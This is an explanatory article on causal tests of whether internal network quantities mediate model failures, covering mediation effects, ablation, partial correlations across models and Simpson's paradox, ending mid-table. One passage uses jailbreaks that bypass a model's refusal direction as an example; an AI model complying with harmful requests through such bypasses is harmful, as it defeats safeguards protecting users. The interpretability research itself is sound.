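# Testing Whether an Internal Quantity Mediates a Model's Failures: Correlation, Ablation and Other Causal Tests

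## What it means for an internal quantity to mediate a failure

A neural network computes its output through many intermediate values, which anyone with the network's weights can record. Researchers who do this often find that an internal quantity (any number computed from the network's activations or weights) varies with the failure rate, which is the share of inputs on which the model errs or misbehaves by a stated criterion. For example, a language model's attention may spread more thinly over the prompt on questions it gets wrong, or a signal associated with refusing harmful requests may weaken on prompts that lead the model to comply.

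In the language of causal inference, an internal quantity mediates a model's failures if a cause produces some or all of its effect on them through that quantity. Epidemiologists and social scientists worked out how to test for mediators in people, and since about 2020 researchers in interpretability, the study of how networks arrive at their outputs, have applied the same ideas to language models. Anyone who wants to fix a model needs to know whether a quantity is a mediator, because correcting it reduces the failures only if it mediates them rather than merely accompanying them. Much of the 2026 work on the question consists of preprints by small teams on small models, so its numbers remain provisional.

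### Network terms and units of analysis

Most of the studies concern transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. An activation is a number the network computes for a particular input, whereas a weight stays the same for all inputs once training ends. At each token position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. Part of that output comes from attention heads, which bring in information from other positions. GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million parameters used throughout this literature, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. Each layer joins its heads' outputs, mixes them with a single linear projection and adds the result to the residual stream (Huang, 2026, *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*).

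A direction is a weighted combination of the entries in such a vector. Projecting the vector onto the direction gives a single number, which may track how strongly the model represents something, such as the harmfulness of a request. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Quest for the Right Mediator* that interpretable features often don't correspond to single neurons, which are the individual entries of the vector. A direction can capture these features, but finding one requires an additional tool, such as a classifier, that isn't part of the original network.

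A study also has a unit of analysis, meaning what one data point is. It can be a whole model, a checkpoint (a saved stage of training), a training run, an input or a component. The unit determines which possible causes of failure vary between data points. Across inputs to a single model, the weights are constant and only the text varies. Across models, size and training data also vary, and across checkpoints the main difference is the amount of training. A quantity might explain why one model fails more often than another without predicting which questions either model will get wrong, so a claim of mediation is incomplete without its unit of analysis.

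### Three claims and their causal graphs

The statement that a quantity is "behind" a model's failures can mean three different things. It can mean that the quantity predicts the failures, that changing the quantity changes them, or that the quantity mediates them, which means that whatever makes the model fail acts through the quantity.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use refusal to illustrate which claims different kinds of evidence support. If the activations at some layer predict whether a model will refuse a request, a researcher may say that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes refusal. If replacing those activations makes the model refuse, the researcher may say that intervening there changes refusal under the conditions tested, but not that they have found *the* refusal mechanism. A mediation claim also involves an upstream cause,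 such as a jailbreak, which is a prompt written to get around a model's refusals. Intervening on a "refusal direction" might reliably produce refusals even if jailbreaks leave that direction unchanged and succeed by changing something else. In that case, the direction would be useful for controlling refusal but would not mediate the jailbreak's effect.

Causal graphs distinguish these possibilities. Each arrow runs from a cause to its effect. In the table, X is whatever makes the model fail, M is the internal quantity, Y is the failure, and C is a confounder, a common cause of M and Y that makes them correlate even if neither causes the other.

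| Structure | Graph | Do M and Y correlate? | Does setting M change Y? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediator | X → M → Y, often with X → Y as well | Usually | Yes |
| Confounder | M ← C → Y | Yes | No |
| By-product of failure | X → Y → M | Yes | No |
| Control that X bypasses | X → Y ← M | Only if M varies for other reasons | Yes |

In the by-product graph, the failure causes the internal quantity. This is possible even though a network produces its output last, because a failure often begins well before the output ends. After a model writes a wrong step, its activations may be unusual over every word that follows, so a researcher who averages the quantity over the whole answer will measure these effects of the failure along with any cause.

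Confounders can also come from inside the network. Joshi and colleagues give the example of an earlier layer that encodes another concept, which then influences both the activations under study and the refusal. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) treat the network as a causal graph in which the input is an ancestor of every node. Any two quantities inside the model therefore share at least one common cause, the input, so we should expect some correlation between a given quantity and the errors even when neither causes the other.

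### The do-operator

To tell the graphs apart, a researcher has to set the quantity instead of just observing it. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the notation do(X = x) for an external action that fixes X at x (Pearl, 2013, *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a 2001 paper that went online later). In the graph, this action deletes every arrow into X and keeps the arrows out of it. In a network, it means overwriting an activation partway through the computation and running the later layers from there.

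Observing an internal quantity M and setting it can give different probabilities of failure, Y. Suppose half of the prompts are long and half are short, and the model fails on 30% of the long ones and 10% of the short ones. Suppose also that M is high on long prompts and low on short ones but has no influence on the answers. The observed failure rate is then 30% when M is high and 10% when it is low. If a researcher forces M high on every input, or low on every input, the failure rate is 20%, the average over long and short prompts. The conditional probability p(Y | M) therefore varies with M even though the interventional probability p(Y | do(M)) is constant.

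### Total, direct and indirect effects

Setting M and observing Y tests whether M affects Y. Showing mediation also requires testing whether X affects M and measuring how much of X's harm to Y passes through M. The epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland took up this problem in 1992, and *Methods in causal inference. Part 2* credits them with clarifying the aim, which is to split a total effect into a natural direct effect and a natural indirect effect. Pearl then used causal graphs to define these effects in a way that holds for nonlinear systems.

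Write x₀ for the clean condition and x₁ for the condition that causes trouble. Let M(x) be the value that the quantity takes of its own accord under x, and Y(x, m) the failure rate when the input condition is x and the quantity has the value m. In this notation Pearl's definitions read:

- Total effect: Y(x₁, M(x₁)) − Y(x₀, M(x₀)), the whole change in failures.
- Natural direct effect: Y(x₁, M(x₀)) − Y(x₀, M(x₀)), the change when the cause is present but the quantity keeps its clean value.
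- Natural indirect effect: Y(x₀, M(x₁)) − Y(x₀, M(x₀)), the change when the cause is absent but the quantity takes the value it would have had under the cause.

The indirect effect was harder to define than the direct effect. Holding M fixed blocks the route through M and leaves the direct route open, but no variable can be held fixed to block only the direct route. Pearl recalls that his 2000 book treated the indirect effect as having no operational meaning. He illustrates his solution with a drug that gives some patients headaches. They take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin also affects the disease. To find the effect that passes through aspirin, researchers would withhold the drug and give each patient as much aspirin as that patient would have taken while on the drug.

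"Natural" means that each individual keeps or receives their own value of M. To measure a controlled direct effect, the experimenter instead assigns one value of M to everyone and compares the outcomes with and without the cause. In a network, replacing a component's output with zero or an average gives every input the same value, so it corresponds to a controlled effect. A natural effect requires the value from each input's matching clean run.

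Natural effects mostly can't be measured in patients because, as Robins and Greenland noted, researchers would have to test the same people twice, once treated and once not. Researchers with only recorded data use regression estimates, which rest on assumptions about confounding. With a neural network, as Vig and colleagues stress, researchers can run the same sentence through the trained model as often as they like, under any intervention they can specify.

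Joshi and colleagues seem more cautious. They hold that, without controlled supervision, claims about what a model would have done on the same prompt under an unobserved intervention remain largely unverifiable. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because rerunning a model with some internal values replaced shows the effect of the replacement but not what those values represent. A quantity labelled "distraction" may also encode the length of the prompt, in which case the replacement changes both.

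Direct and indirect effects can have opposite signs. Pearl's example, taken from Hesslow, is a contraceptive pill suspected of causing thrombosis. Pregnancy also raises the risk of thrombosis, so the pill may raise the risk directly while lowering it by preventing pregnancies. A total effect near zero therefore doesn't prove that the mediator carries no effect, and the share of the total effect that is mediated can be negative or exceed 100%.

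### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, adding irrelevant text to a question-answering model's prompts raises its error rate from 10% to 40% and also shifts an internal quantity, such as the entropy of attention in one layer. The researcher then runs the model under two hybrid conditions. In the first, the prompts include the irrelevant text, but the researcher sets the quantity to its value from the run without that text. In the second, the prompts omit the irrelevant text, but the researcher sets the quantity to its value from the run that included it.

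| Text | Quantity | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 10% |
| Distracting | Distracted | 40% |
| Distracting | Clean | 25% |
| Clean | Distracted | 20% |

The total effect is 40 − 10 = 30 points. The natural direct effect is 25 − 10 = 15 points, which is the rise that remains when the quantity is held at its clean value. The natural indirect effect is 20 − 10 = 10 points, so the quantity mediates a third of the total effect.

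Another way to measure the effect that passes through the quantity is to restore the quantity to its clean value in the distracted run. Errors then fall from 40% to 25%, a drop of 15 points, or half of the total effect.

The gap comes from an interaction between the quantity and the text. Changing the quantity from its clean value to its distracted value raises the failure rate by 10 points on clean text and by 15 points on distracting text. These rates could arise if, out of 100 questions, the model fails 10 regardless, 15 more whenever the text is distracting, another 10 whenever the quantity has its distracted value, and a last 5 only when both hold. The indirect effect includes those last 5 when it is measured on distracting text, because restoring the quantity to its clean value prevents them, but not when it is measured on clean text, because they require the distracting text.

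The extra 5 points also explain why the direct and indirect effects, both measured from the clean side, sum to 25 points instead of the total of 30. Pearl proved that the total effect always equals the direct effect in one direction minus the indirect effect of the reverse change. The indirect effect of going back from distracted to clean is 25 − 40 = −15 points, and 15 − (−15) = 30. Adding the direct and indirect effects from the same side gives the total only when there is no interaction. *Mediation Analysis With Intermediate Confounding* gives Robins and Greenland's proposed condition, that the direct effect on each individual must be the same at every value of the mediator. In the example even the average direct effect differs, from 15 points at the clean value to 20 at the distracted one, so the condition fails.

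Interactions can be much larger than this. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated, and the treatment works only with aspirin. The natural direct effect is therefore zero. If aspirin alone does nothing for the disease, the natural indirect effect is also zero, even though the treatment cures the patient. But removing the aspirin from a treated patient undoes the entire cure, so by that measure the share mediated is 100%.

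Published definitions differ on which side to start from. Vig and colleagues measure from the clean side, which in the example gives a direct effect of 15 points and an indirect effect of 10. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, measure both effects from the changed input, here the distracted side, which gives 20 and 15. Both conventions are legitimate, but they suit different practical questions. The distracted-side indirect effect shows what repairing the quantity would achieve while users keep pasting in irrelevant text, while the clean-side one shows whether a shift in the quantity could do damage by itself. A reported share is hard to interpret without its starting point, unless the interaction is known to be small.

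### How mediation analysis reached language models

In Mueller and colleagues' account, when large pretrained language models arrived in the late 2010s, researchers studied them mainly with probes, simple classifiers trained to read a property from a network's activations. Probing showed that the models contained a great deal of grammatical information but often left open whether they used it. A few groups began to intervene on activations in 2017 and 2018. The approach became popular in 2020, when Vig and colleagues applied Pearl's direct and indirect effects, treating individual neurons and attention heads as the mediators.

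They studied gender bias. Given "The nurse said that", GPT-2 assigned a probability of about 3.1% to "he" as the next word and 22.4% to "she", a ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio rose to 13.1. They defined the total effect as the proportional change, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. To measure a neuron's indirect effect, they kept the sentence about the nurse and gave that one neuron the value it had taken in the sentence about the man. To measure the direct effect, they used the sentence about the man and held the neuron at its value from the sentence about the nurse. The same steps work with any measure of failure in place of the ratio.

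Two results affect how to interpret the share of an effect that a component mediates. On sentences with ambiguous pronouns, intervening on only 10 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads matched the effect of intervening on all of them. The direct and indirect effects also added up to roughly the total effect, which surprised the researchers because nothing guarantees this in a nonlinear system. On sentences about professions, the indirect effects of the same model's neurons summed to 4.0 when measured separately, but changing all the neurons together produced an indirect effect of 112.3. Components can therefore interact with each other as well as with the input, and a neuron with a tiny individual effect may still belong to a group that accounts for most of the bias.

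Mediation analysis measures the size of an effect that passes through some part of the network, but it is less useful for finding out what that part represents. Geiger and colleagues' theory of causal abstraction covers both. It starts with a small causal model whose variables people can understand, and matches each variable to a set of activations or to directions spread across many of them. The small model is a faithful simplification if every intervention on one of its variables has the same result as the matching intervention on the network.

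Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a network they built by hand. It receives four shapes and has to judge whether the first two have the same relation (equal or unequal) as the last two. The proposed small model has one variable for whether the first pair match and another for whether the second pair match. To test it, they replace the activations assigned to a variable with those from a run on different shapes, and check whether the network's answer changes exactly as the small model predicts. With three possible shapes, there are 81 inputs and therefore 6,561 pairs of inputs for swaps of a single variable. The network's answer matched the prediction in every case.

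Mediation is the special case in which the small model is a chain of three variables, X → Z → Y. If the chain is a correct abstraction with no direct arrow from X to Y, the activations corresponding to Z mediate the whole effect of changing the input. The general theory also allows more variables, other patterns of arrows, and degrees of faithfulness for models that fit only approximately. A fully specified algorithm requires more testing than a single indirect effect because it makes predictions about far more interventions.

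### Needed for correct answers, yet no explanation of the errors

Ablation, the most common intervention in this field, removes a component or direction by replacing its value with zero, an average or a value from another input. It is easy to mistake for a test of mediation.

Suppose that one attention head in the invented model copies names from the question into the answer, and that it works equally well with and without distracting text. Removing the head raises the error rate to 90%, so the model needs it to answer correctly. But restoring the head's clean value in a distracted run changes nothing, because the distraction never disturbed it. The error rate stays at 40%, so the indirect effect is zero and the head accounts for none of the 30 points of error that the distraction adds. An explanation of the errors has to involve something that differs between the runs that fail and the runs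 that succeed.

Ablation also puts the head in a state that may never occur in the failures themselves. Huang notes that setting a head's contribution to exactly zero produces an activation that never occurred in training, so part of the damage may come from the unfamiliar value. If a quantity transmits the distraction, restoring its clean value should reduce errors on distracted prompts.

*Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) defines a component as necessary for a behaviour if removing it reliably damages the behaviour. Necessity in this sense does not establish what information the component carries or why the model needs it. For a stronger claim, the paper requires transfer between prompts. Moving the component's activation into a matched prompt that calls for a different computation should shift the answer toward the source prompt's computation more than matched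 controls do. Geiger and colleagues similarly observe that ablations can test whether a model uses a concept but do not characterise how.

### The ladder of claims

Several papers from 2026 arrange these distinctions as a ladder to show how much a given experiment supports. Huang's version has five rungs: correlation, decodability, intervention effect, specific causal contribution and mechanistic role. Correlation requires that the quantity and the failures vary together. Decodability requires that a probe can read the property from the activations. An intervention effect means that changing the component changes the behaviour, ideally by more than a matched control (the same intervention on a random or comparable component). A specific causal contribution means that the intervention damages the behaviour in question much more than unrelated tasks. A mechanistic role requires an account of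 what the component computes. Huang cites no source for the ladder and places the paper's own result, from ablating heads in GPT-2 small, at "intervention effect".

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) lists six levels of claims about features. The lowest requires only that some decoder with access to the activations predicts the feature better than a specified predictor without that access. The highest requires that an account in terms of features predicts counterfactual outcomes it was not fitted to. The paper cautions that meeting one level does not always imply meeting another, so the order is a rough guide. For example, a value can be readable even when the data do not determine which direction encodes it.

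The step from decodability to intervention effect has drawn the most attention. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) calls a quantity readable if a linear probe decodes it above chance, and causal if an edit along the probe's direction shifts the answer score more than matched null edits do. According to its title, representations become readable before they become causal. If so, a probe can succeed on a signal that does not yet influence the model's answers. In *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), a cue in the prompt changed the models' decisions, and the researchers located and recovered structure related to the cue inside the models. But in the main analysis of three models, none of three methods gave evidence of causal sensitivity to the cue that survived its control. The paper concludes only that causal use was "not established" for the pathways tested, since the cue might act in ways that the three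 methods don't cover.

An intervention's measured effect also depends on which outcome the researcher counts. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) examines models that reason in writing before they answer. Swapping in a full internal state from another point in the text redirected the next answer the model mentioned in 70% of items, compared with 8.6% when the state came from a random position in the same text. The final answer changed in 0.5% of the swapped items and in 0.3% without any intervention. The swap therefore appears to have a large effect only if the researcher counts next mentions rather than final answers. The authors describe the experiment as exploratory and decline to conclude that the final answer is insensitive to the state, because they had not decided in advance how small an effect would count as none.

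Establishing that a quantity mediates a failure takes two kinds of evidence. Intervening on the quantity must change the failures, and the cause of the failures must move the quantity by enough to account for the resulting errors. Showing that a component makes a specific causal contribution to the task is not enough, even if that contribution is well understood, because the component can still be unaffected by whatever causes the failures, as the name-copying head was.

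## Correlations across models and confounding by scale

The easiest way to look for a link between an internal quantity and failures is to compare models that are already trained. A researcher computes the quantity for each model, measures each model's error rate on the same test, and plots one against the other. Each model is one data point, however many questions it answers. Because researchers don't have to train or alter any models, some of these studies cover hundreds of them.

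Models of different sizes differ in almost every way at once. A larger model usually has more layers, has a longer residual stream vector and is trained with more compute. Larger models also make fewer errors on most tests, so any quantity that rises or falls steadily with model size, such as the disk space the weights take up, will correlate with the error rate whether or not it contributes to the errors.

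Model size explains part of the correlation between models' scores on different tasks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) analyzes public leaderboard results on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language problems. The average rank correlation between two tasks was 0.64, so a model that did well on one tended to do well on the others. After Kearns subtracted the part of each score predicted by a curve fitted to the logarithm of parameter count, the average fell to 0.48. Other differences between models must account for the remaining correlation.

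### Partial correlation

The usual remedy is the partial correlation, which is the correlation between two variables after the linear contribution of a third is removed from both. To remove the contribution of size, the researcher fits one straight line that predicts the internal quantity from log size and another that predicts the error rate from log size. The partial correlation is the correlation between the two sets of residuals, the differences between the actual and predicted values.

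It can also be computed from the three ordinary correlations. Let *a* be the correlation of the quantity with the error rate, *b* the correlation of the quantity with log size, and *c* the correlation of log size with the error rate. Then:

partial correlation = (a − b × c) / √((1 − b²)(1 − c²))

Suppose a researcher measures eight models and finds a = 0.80, b = −0.90 and c = −0.85. If the quantity and the errors were related only through their dependence on size, we would expect a correlation of b × c = 0.765. The observed correlation of 0.80 is strong, but it is only 0.035 higher than that. Dividing 0.035 by √(0.19 × 0.2775), or about 0.23, gives a partial correlation of about 0.15.

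The small denominator makes the result sensitive to small changes in a. The partial correlation would be 0.37 if a were 0.85 instead of 0.80, and −0.07 if a were 0.75. With only eight models, the confidence interval around 0.15 also runs from strongly negative to strongly positive.

Many studies use Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the models' rankings instead of their raw values. The same formula then applies to the three rank correlations.

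A partial correlation controls only for the variable the researcher supplies, and parameter count is an incomplete measure of scale. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) includes two models with nearly the same number of parameters, BLOOM-560M and Qwen3-0.6B. BLOOM's developers trained on 350 billion tokens, while Qwen3's trained on about 36 trillion. After further training on English examples of five tasks, the BLOOM model averaged 0.44 on the same tasks in other languages and the Qwen3 model averaged about 0.56. Controlling for parameter count does not account for the hundredfold difference in training data, which can still confound the comparison.

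### Effects at a fixed size and effects of size

Researchers who control for model size are asking whether the quantity affects errors among models of the same size. They could instead ask whether size reduces errors *through* the quantity. Both questions can share a causal graph in which size influences the quantity, the quantity influences errors, and size also influences errors by other routes. Size is a confounder in the first question, but in the second it is the upstream cause X and the quantity is the proposed mediator.

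If all the relationships are linear and nothing else confounds them, we can answer both questions with the eight-model example. When errors are regressed on the quantity and log size together, with every variable measured in standard deviations, the coefficients are 0.18 for the quantity and −0.68 for log size. Raising log size by one standard deviation lowers the quantity by 0.90, which in turn lowers errors by 0.90 × 0.18, or about 0.17. In total, it lowers errors by 0.85, so the quantity mediates about a fifth of the effect of size.

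The estimate depends heavily on *c*. If log size correlated with errors at −0.72 instead of −0.85, the data would fit a chain in which size affects errors only through the quantity, because −0.90 × 0.80 = −0.72. The partial correlation between the quantity and errors would then be 0.50. Eight models are too few to distinguish these two cases reliably.

If size determines the quantity exactly, all models of the same size have the same value, and we cannot estimate the quantity's effect at a fixed size from the data. The whole benefit of scale could still come through the quantity. A partial correlation near zero is therefore evidence against mediation only if the quantity varies enough among models of similar size for an effect to be detectable.

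### What to control for

When comparing models, the main confounders to control for are size, training data and model family (a set of models that one developer has built to a common design). Members of a family usually share an architecture, a tokenizer and most of their training data, and any of these may alter both the internal quantity and the error rate.

The quantity may affect overall accuracy, in which case controlling for overall accuracy can hide a real effect. Suppose that a weak mechanism for copying names causes errors on many tests and so lowers a model's overall accuracy. Comparing only models with equal overall accuracy would remove most of this effect from the comparison. If the quantity correlates with overall accuracy at −0.60, overall accuracy correlates with the errors under study at −0.90, and the quantity is related to those errors only through overall accuracy, then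 the quantity correlates with the errors at 0.54. The partial correlation given overall accuracy is exactly zero, even though the effect is real.

Over-control can even reverse the sign of the correlation. Among models with equal overall accuracy, those with weak copying must have some compensating advantage, such as better training data. If the better data also prevents the errors under study, weak copying will appear to reduce those errors.

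Controlling for capability can still show whether a measure predicts one particular outcome or just good models in general. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, did this in 205 models with a behavioural measure, the length up to which a model can usually count a row of identical items exactly. Among public benchmarks, only the task horizon from the evaluation organisation METR, which measures how long a task models can complete, still correlated with counting after they controlled for general capability. Knowledge and coding benchmarks correlated weakly or only through general capability.

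The surviving correlation suggests that counting ability helps predict performance on long tasks beyond what a general index predicts. The correlations that disappeared are harder to interpret, because counting ability might have no bearing on coding, or both might depend on an ability that the general index already includes. Dai and Fan only hypothesize that long tasks depend on whatever limits counting.

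A capability index is also an imperfect substitute for size. Kearns fitted a standard factor model, which explains many scores with a few underlying variables, to the 19 tasks. One factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the factors explained. The thesis describes this factor as an apparent proxy for model scale, but log size predicted only 47% of its variation. The rest reflects other things, possibly including effects of the quantity a researcher wants to study. Controlling for such an index can therefore leave some of the confounding by size in place and remove some of the real effect.

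### Simpson's paradox and the measures of generalisation

Family differences can do more than inflate a correlation. Consider six hypothetical models from two families:

| Model | Quantity | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1 | 30% |
| A2 | 2 | 25% |
| A3 | 3 | 20% |
| B1 | 5 | 50% |
| B2 | 6 | 45% |
| B3 | 7 | 40% |

Within each family, errors fall as the quantity rises, and the correlation is −1. Across all six models, the correlation is +0.71 because family B has both higher values and more errors. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds in every group disappears or reverses when the groups are pooled.

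Researchers studying generalisation, or how well networks perform on data they were not trained on, dealt with this problem on a large scale before it came up with language models. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, trained more than 10,000 small image classifiers and computed over 40 measures for each, including the size of the weights and the sharpness of the loss around them. They tested which measures tracked the gap between training and test performance.

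They varied training settings such as depth, width and learning rate so they could compare networks that differed in only one of them. For each setting, they computed the rank correlation within these matched groups and averaged the results. A measure could no longer score well merely because deeper networks had both higher values and larger gaps. Several measures based on the size of the weights correlated with the gap in the opposite direction from what theory suggested, while some measures of sharpness did well.

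Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) objected in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* that an average can hide failures. A measure might correctly predict the effect of changing the width and the learning rate but get the effect of depth backwards, and still score well on average. They argued that a measure that explained generalisation should work whichever setting changes. They therefore judged each measure by its worst case, and found that none predicted the direction of change better than chance.

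In *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, Martin and Mahoney (2021) found a Simpson's paradox in networks from a public contest on predicting generalisation. Measures of the size of the weights predicted generalisation well across the whole collection but could do poorly among networks of the same depth. Measures of the shape of the weights' spectrum, which describes how unevenly a weight matrix stretches its inputs in different directions, worked within each depth but could fail when depths were mixed. A researcher who looked only at the pooled data would have preferred the size measures, even though they were a less reliable guide to the effect of changing a training setting at a given depth.

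A similar pattern appears among released vision models. Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning*, compared several internal measures of 260 models with the models' accuracy on six image classification datasets. One measure, RankMe, estimates how many directions a model's representations use. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs of everyday objects, RankMe's correlation with accuracy was only 0.24 across all models, but 0.60, 0.82, 0.84 and 0.90 within the four architecture classes.

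Those higher figures may be largely due to model size. RankMe cannot exceed the length of the representation vector and tends to grow with it, so wider models usually score higher. On Flowers-102, a flower species identification task, RankMe's correlations within the four classes ranged from 0.36 to 0.70. When Arputharaj and colleagues divided RankMe by the vector's length, all four correlations became negative, ranging from −0.29 to −0.82.

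Dividing RankMe by the vector's length does not fully control for width, though. In their simulations, RankMe often grew more slowly than the vector. When that happens, the ratio falls as models get wider, so it will correlate negatively with accuracy if wider models are better. A partial correlation given width, computed within each architecture, would separate the two explanations better than either figure.

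### Intrinsic dimension with size removed

Arputharaj and colleagues applied the partial correlation to intrinsic dimension, the measure that did best across their whole collection. It estimates how many independent coordinates are needed to describe the representations, which may lie on a curved surface inside a much larger space. For each image, they found the two other images with the closest representations and divided the larger distance by the smaller. In a space of many dimensions, the second-closest image is usually only slightly farther away than the closest. The estimate is the number of images divided by the sum of the logarithms of these ratios, so ratios close to 1 give a high dimension.

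Models with a lower intrinsic dimension tended to be more accurate. The correlations with size removed cover the 255 models with available parameter counts. The last column shows how many architecture classes had a negative and statistically significant ordinary correlation.

| Dataset | All models | Size removed | Architecture classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (objects) | −0.63 | −0.67 | 4 of 4 |
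| Flowers-102 | −0.76 | −0.66 | 4 of 4 |
| CIFAR-100 (objects) | −0.60 | −0.43 | 3 of 4 |
| Food-101 (dishes) | −0.37 | −0.21 | 2 of 4 |
| Places-365 (scenes) | −0.18 | −0.02 | 2 of 4 |

Controlling for model size eliminated an already weak correlation on Places-365, weakened the correlation on Food-101 and CIFAR-100, and slightly strengthened it on ImageNet. Arputharaj and colleagues caution that the ImageNet result may not carry over to unfamiliar images, because most of the models had ImageNet in their training data. They report that the correlation also stayed significant on the sixth dataset, EuroSAT, which consists of satellite images, but only in one architecture class.

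The evidence is therefore strongest for ImageNet and Flowers-102, where the relationship remains after controlling for model size and appears in every architecture class. On CIFAR-100, the partial correlation controlling for size was −0.43, but the ordinary correlation among the 64 ResNets, an older type of image network, was only −0.06. Neither analysis accounts for size and architecture together, because the first pools the architectures and the second doesn't control for size. The correlation also varied with training method on Food-101, where intrinsic dimension correlated with accuracy at −0.73 among 32 models trained without labels, but at a non-significant −0.23 among 209 trained with them.

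Even when intrinsic dimension predicts accuracy among models of the same size, it is unclear which influences the other. A low dimension might make categories easier to separate, or training that separates categories well might lower the dimension as a side effect.

### Within-family permutation

Another way to deal with family differences is to ask how large a correlation they would produce on their own. A permutation test does this by shuffling the data:

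1. Compute the correlation between the quantity and the error rate across all models.
2. Within each family, reassign the error rates at random among its members. Every family keeps the same set of error rates, so its average doesn't change.
3. Recompute the correlation across all models.
4. Repeat the shuffle thousands of times.
5. Find the share of shuffles that give a correlation at least as high as the original. This is the p-value.

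The six-model example has only 36 possible arrangements, six within each family. Their pooled correlations range from 0.71 to 1.00, so the observed 0.71 is the lowest value possible given the difference between the families. The p-value is therefore 1, and the positive correlation, though it seems strong, is no evidence that higher values go with more errors within a family.

Holmström and colleagues used this test on 21 base models, meaning models without instruction tuning, with 125 million to 14 billion parameters. The models came from four multilingual families and OPT, a mainly English one. The outcome was cross-lingual transfer: they trained each model further on English examples of a task, tested it in other languages, and averaged its scores over five tasks. They wanted to know which measure of shared representations between languages best predicted transfer, and compared four:

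- Interlingual local overlap (ILO) looks at the five nearest neighbours of each token's representation and scores how thoroughly they mix languages.
- Average neuron-wise correlation (ANC) checks whether each neuron responds alike to a sentence and its translation.
- Gaussian-mixture dominance (λ) counts tokens that fit another language's cluster better than their own, after a compression step that keeps only the directions with the most variance.
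- Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares the overall pattern of similarities between sentences in two languages.

The last column of the table gives the rank correlation within each of the four families that have five models, in the order BLOOM, OPT, Qwen3, XGLM. The fifth family, SmolLM3, contributed only one model, so the shuffle leaves it in place.

| Measure | All models | Size removed | Within-family p | Each family |
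|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILO | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.014 | 0.90, 1.00, 1.00, −0.10 |
| ANC | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.90, 1.00, 0.70, −0.70 |
| λ | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.056 | 0.60, −0.90, 0.70, 0.30 |
| CKA | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.93 | 0.00, −0.40, −0.50, −0.10 |

ILO and ANC are almost indistinguishable in the first two columns, but only ILO passes the within-family test. ANC correlates positively with transfer in three of the four families but still fails, because the pooled correlation gives more weight to families whose members lie far apart in the overall ranking. CKA's correlation is slightly positive across all models but zero or negative in every family, which is a mild Simpson's paradox.

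For λ, model family affected the measurement itself. The compression step left only two dimensions in most BLOOM models and in all the Qwen3 and SmolLM3 models, but hundreds or thousands in XGLM. At the layers where λ was high, a probe limited to those two dimensions identified a token's language no better than chance, while a probe on the discarded dimensions was 96–99% accurate. A high λ therefore showed that the compression had discarded language information that the model still had. XGLM-4.5B and the largest OPT model both had a λ of 0.03, even though XGLM-4.5B transferred far better.

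Holmström and colleagues recommend ILO as the only measure that passed all their controls, but stress that their results are correlational and that diverse training data could promote both sharing and transfer. Their tables also show that shuffling within families does not control for size. In BLOOM, OPT and Qwen3, ILO rises with every increase in parameter count, so it ranks the models within each of those families exactly as size does. In their published scores, parameter count correlates with transfer at 0.90 in BLOOM and XGLM and at 1.00 in OPT and Qwen3, at least as strongly as ILO does in every family.

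XGLM is the only family in which the models' order by ILO differs from their order by size, so it is the only one that could show ILO predicting transfer independently of size rank. Its transfer scores follow size instead. The largest XGLM model has the lowest ILO in the family, 0.24, and the highest transfer score, about 0.60. Five models are too few to conclude much from. The partial correlation of 0.84 doesn't settle the question either, because it controls for size but not for differences between families, while comparing models within a family controls for family but not for size.

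Comparing languages within a single model avoids both, since size and family are constant. Holmström and colleagues computed ILO separately for nine languages other than English and found that it correlated positively with transfer in 20 of the 21 models, with a median correlation of 0.68. The association held after they controlled for the vocabulary each language shares with English. The obvious remaining confounder is the amount of training text in each language, but only BLOOM, of the five families, has detailed public figures for that.

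## What a correlation over a few models can show

Even after controlling for size and family, a correlation over a few models is imprecise, because a different set of eight models would have given a different correlation. A confidence interval shows how far off the estimate could plausibly be by chance alone.

Correlations can't exceed 1, so the chance errors around a high correlation are lopsided. The statistician Ronald Fisher's solution was to convert the correlation r to another scale, z, on which the errors are roughly symmetrical and their size depends only on n, the number of models:

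z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3)

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of z, and the researcher converts both ends back to correlations. In the eight-model example, r = 0.80 gives z = 1.10 with a standard error of 1/√5, or about 0.45, so the interval for the correlation runs from 0.22 to 0.96.

Controlling for a variable reduces the effective sample size by one, so the partial correlation has a standard error of 1/√(n − 4), or 0.50. The interval around the partial correlation of 0.15 runs from −0.68 to 0.81. After controlling for model size, eight models are too few to show whether the quantity is associated with more errors or fewer.

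### Significance, power and inflated results

With eight independent models, a correlation is significant at the 5% level only if its absolute value is above about 0.71. If the quantity and the errors were unrelated, a correlation that large would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. The table shows how this threshold and a study's power depend on the number of models. Power is the probability that a study detects a real relationship of a given strength, computed here from Fisher's approximation.

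| Independent models | Smallest significant r | Interval around an observed r of 0.50 | Power if the true r is 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
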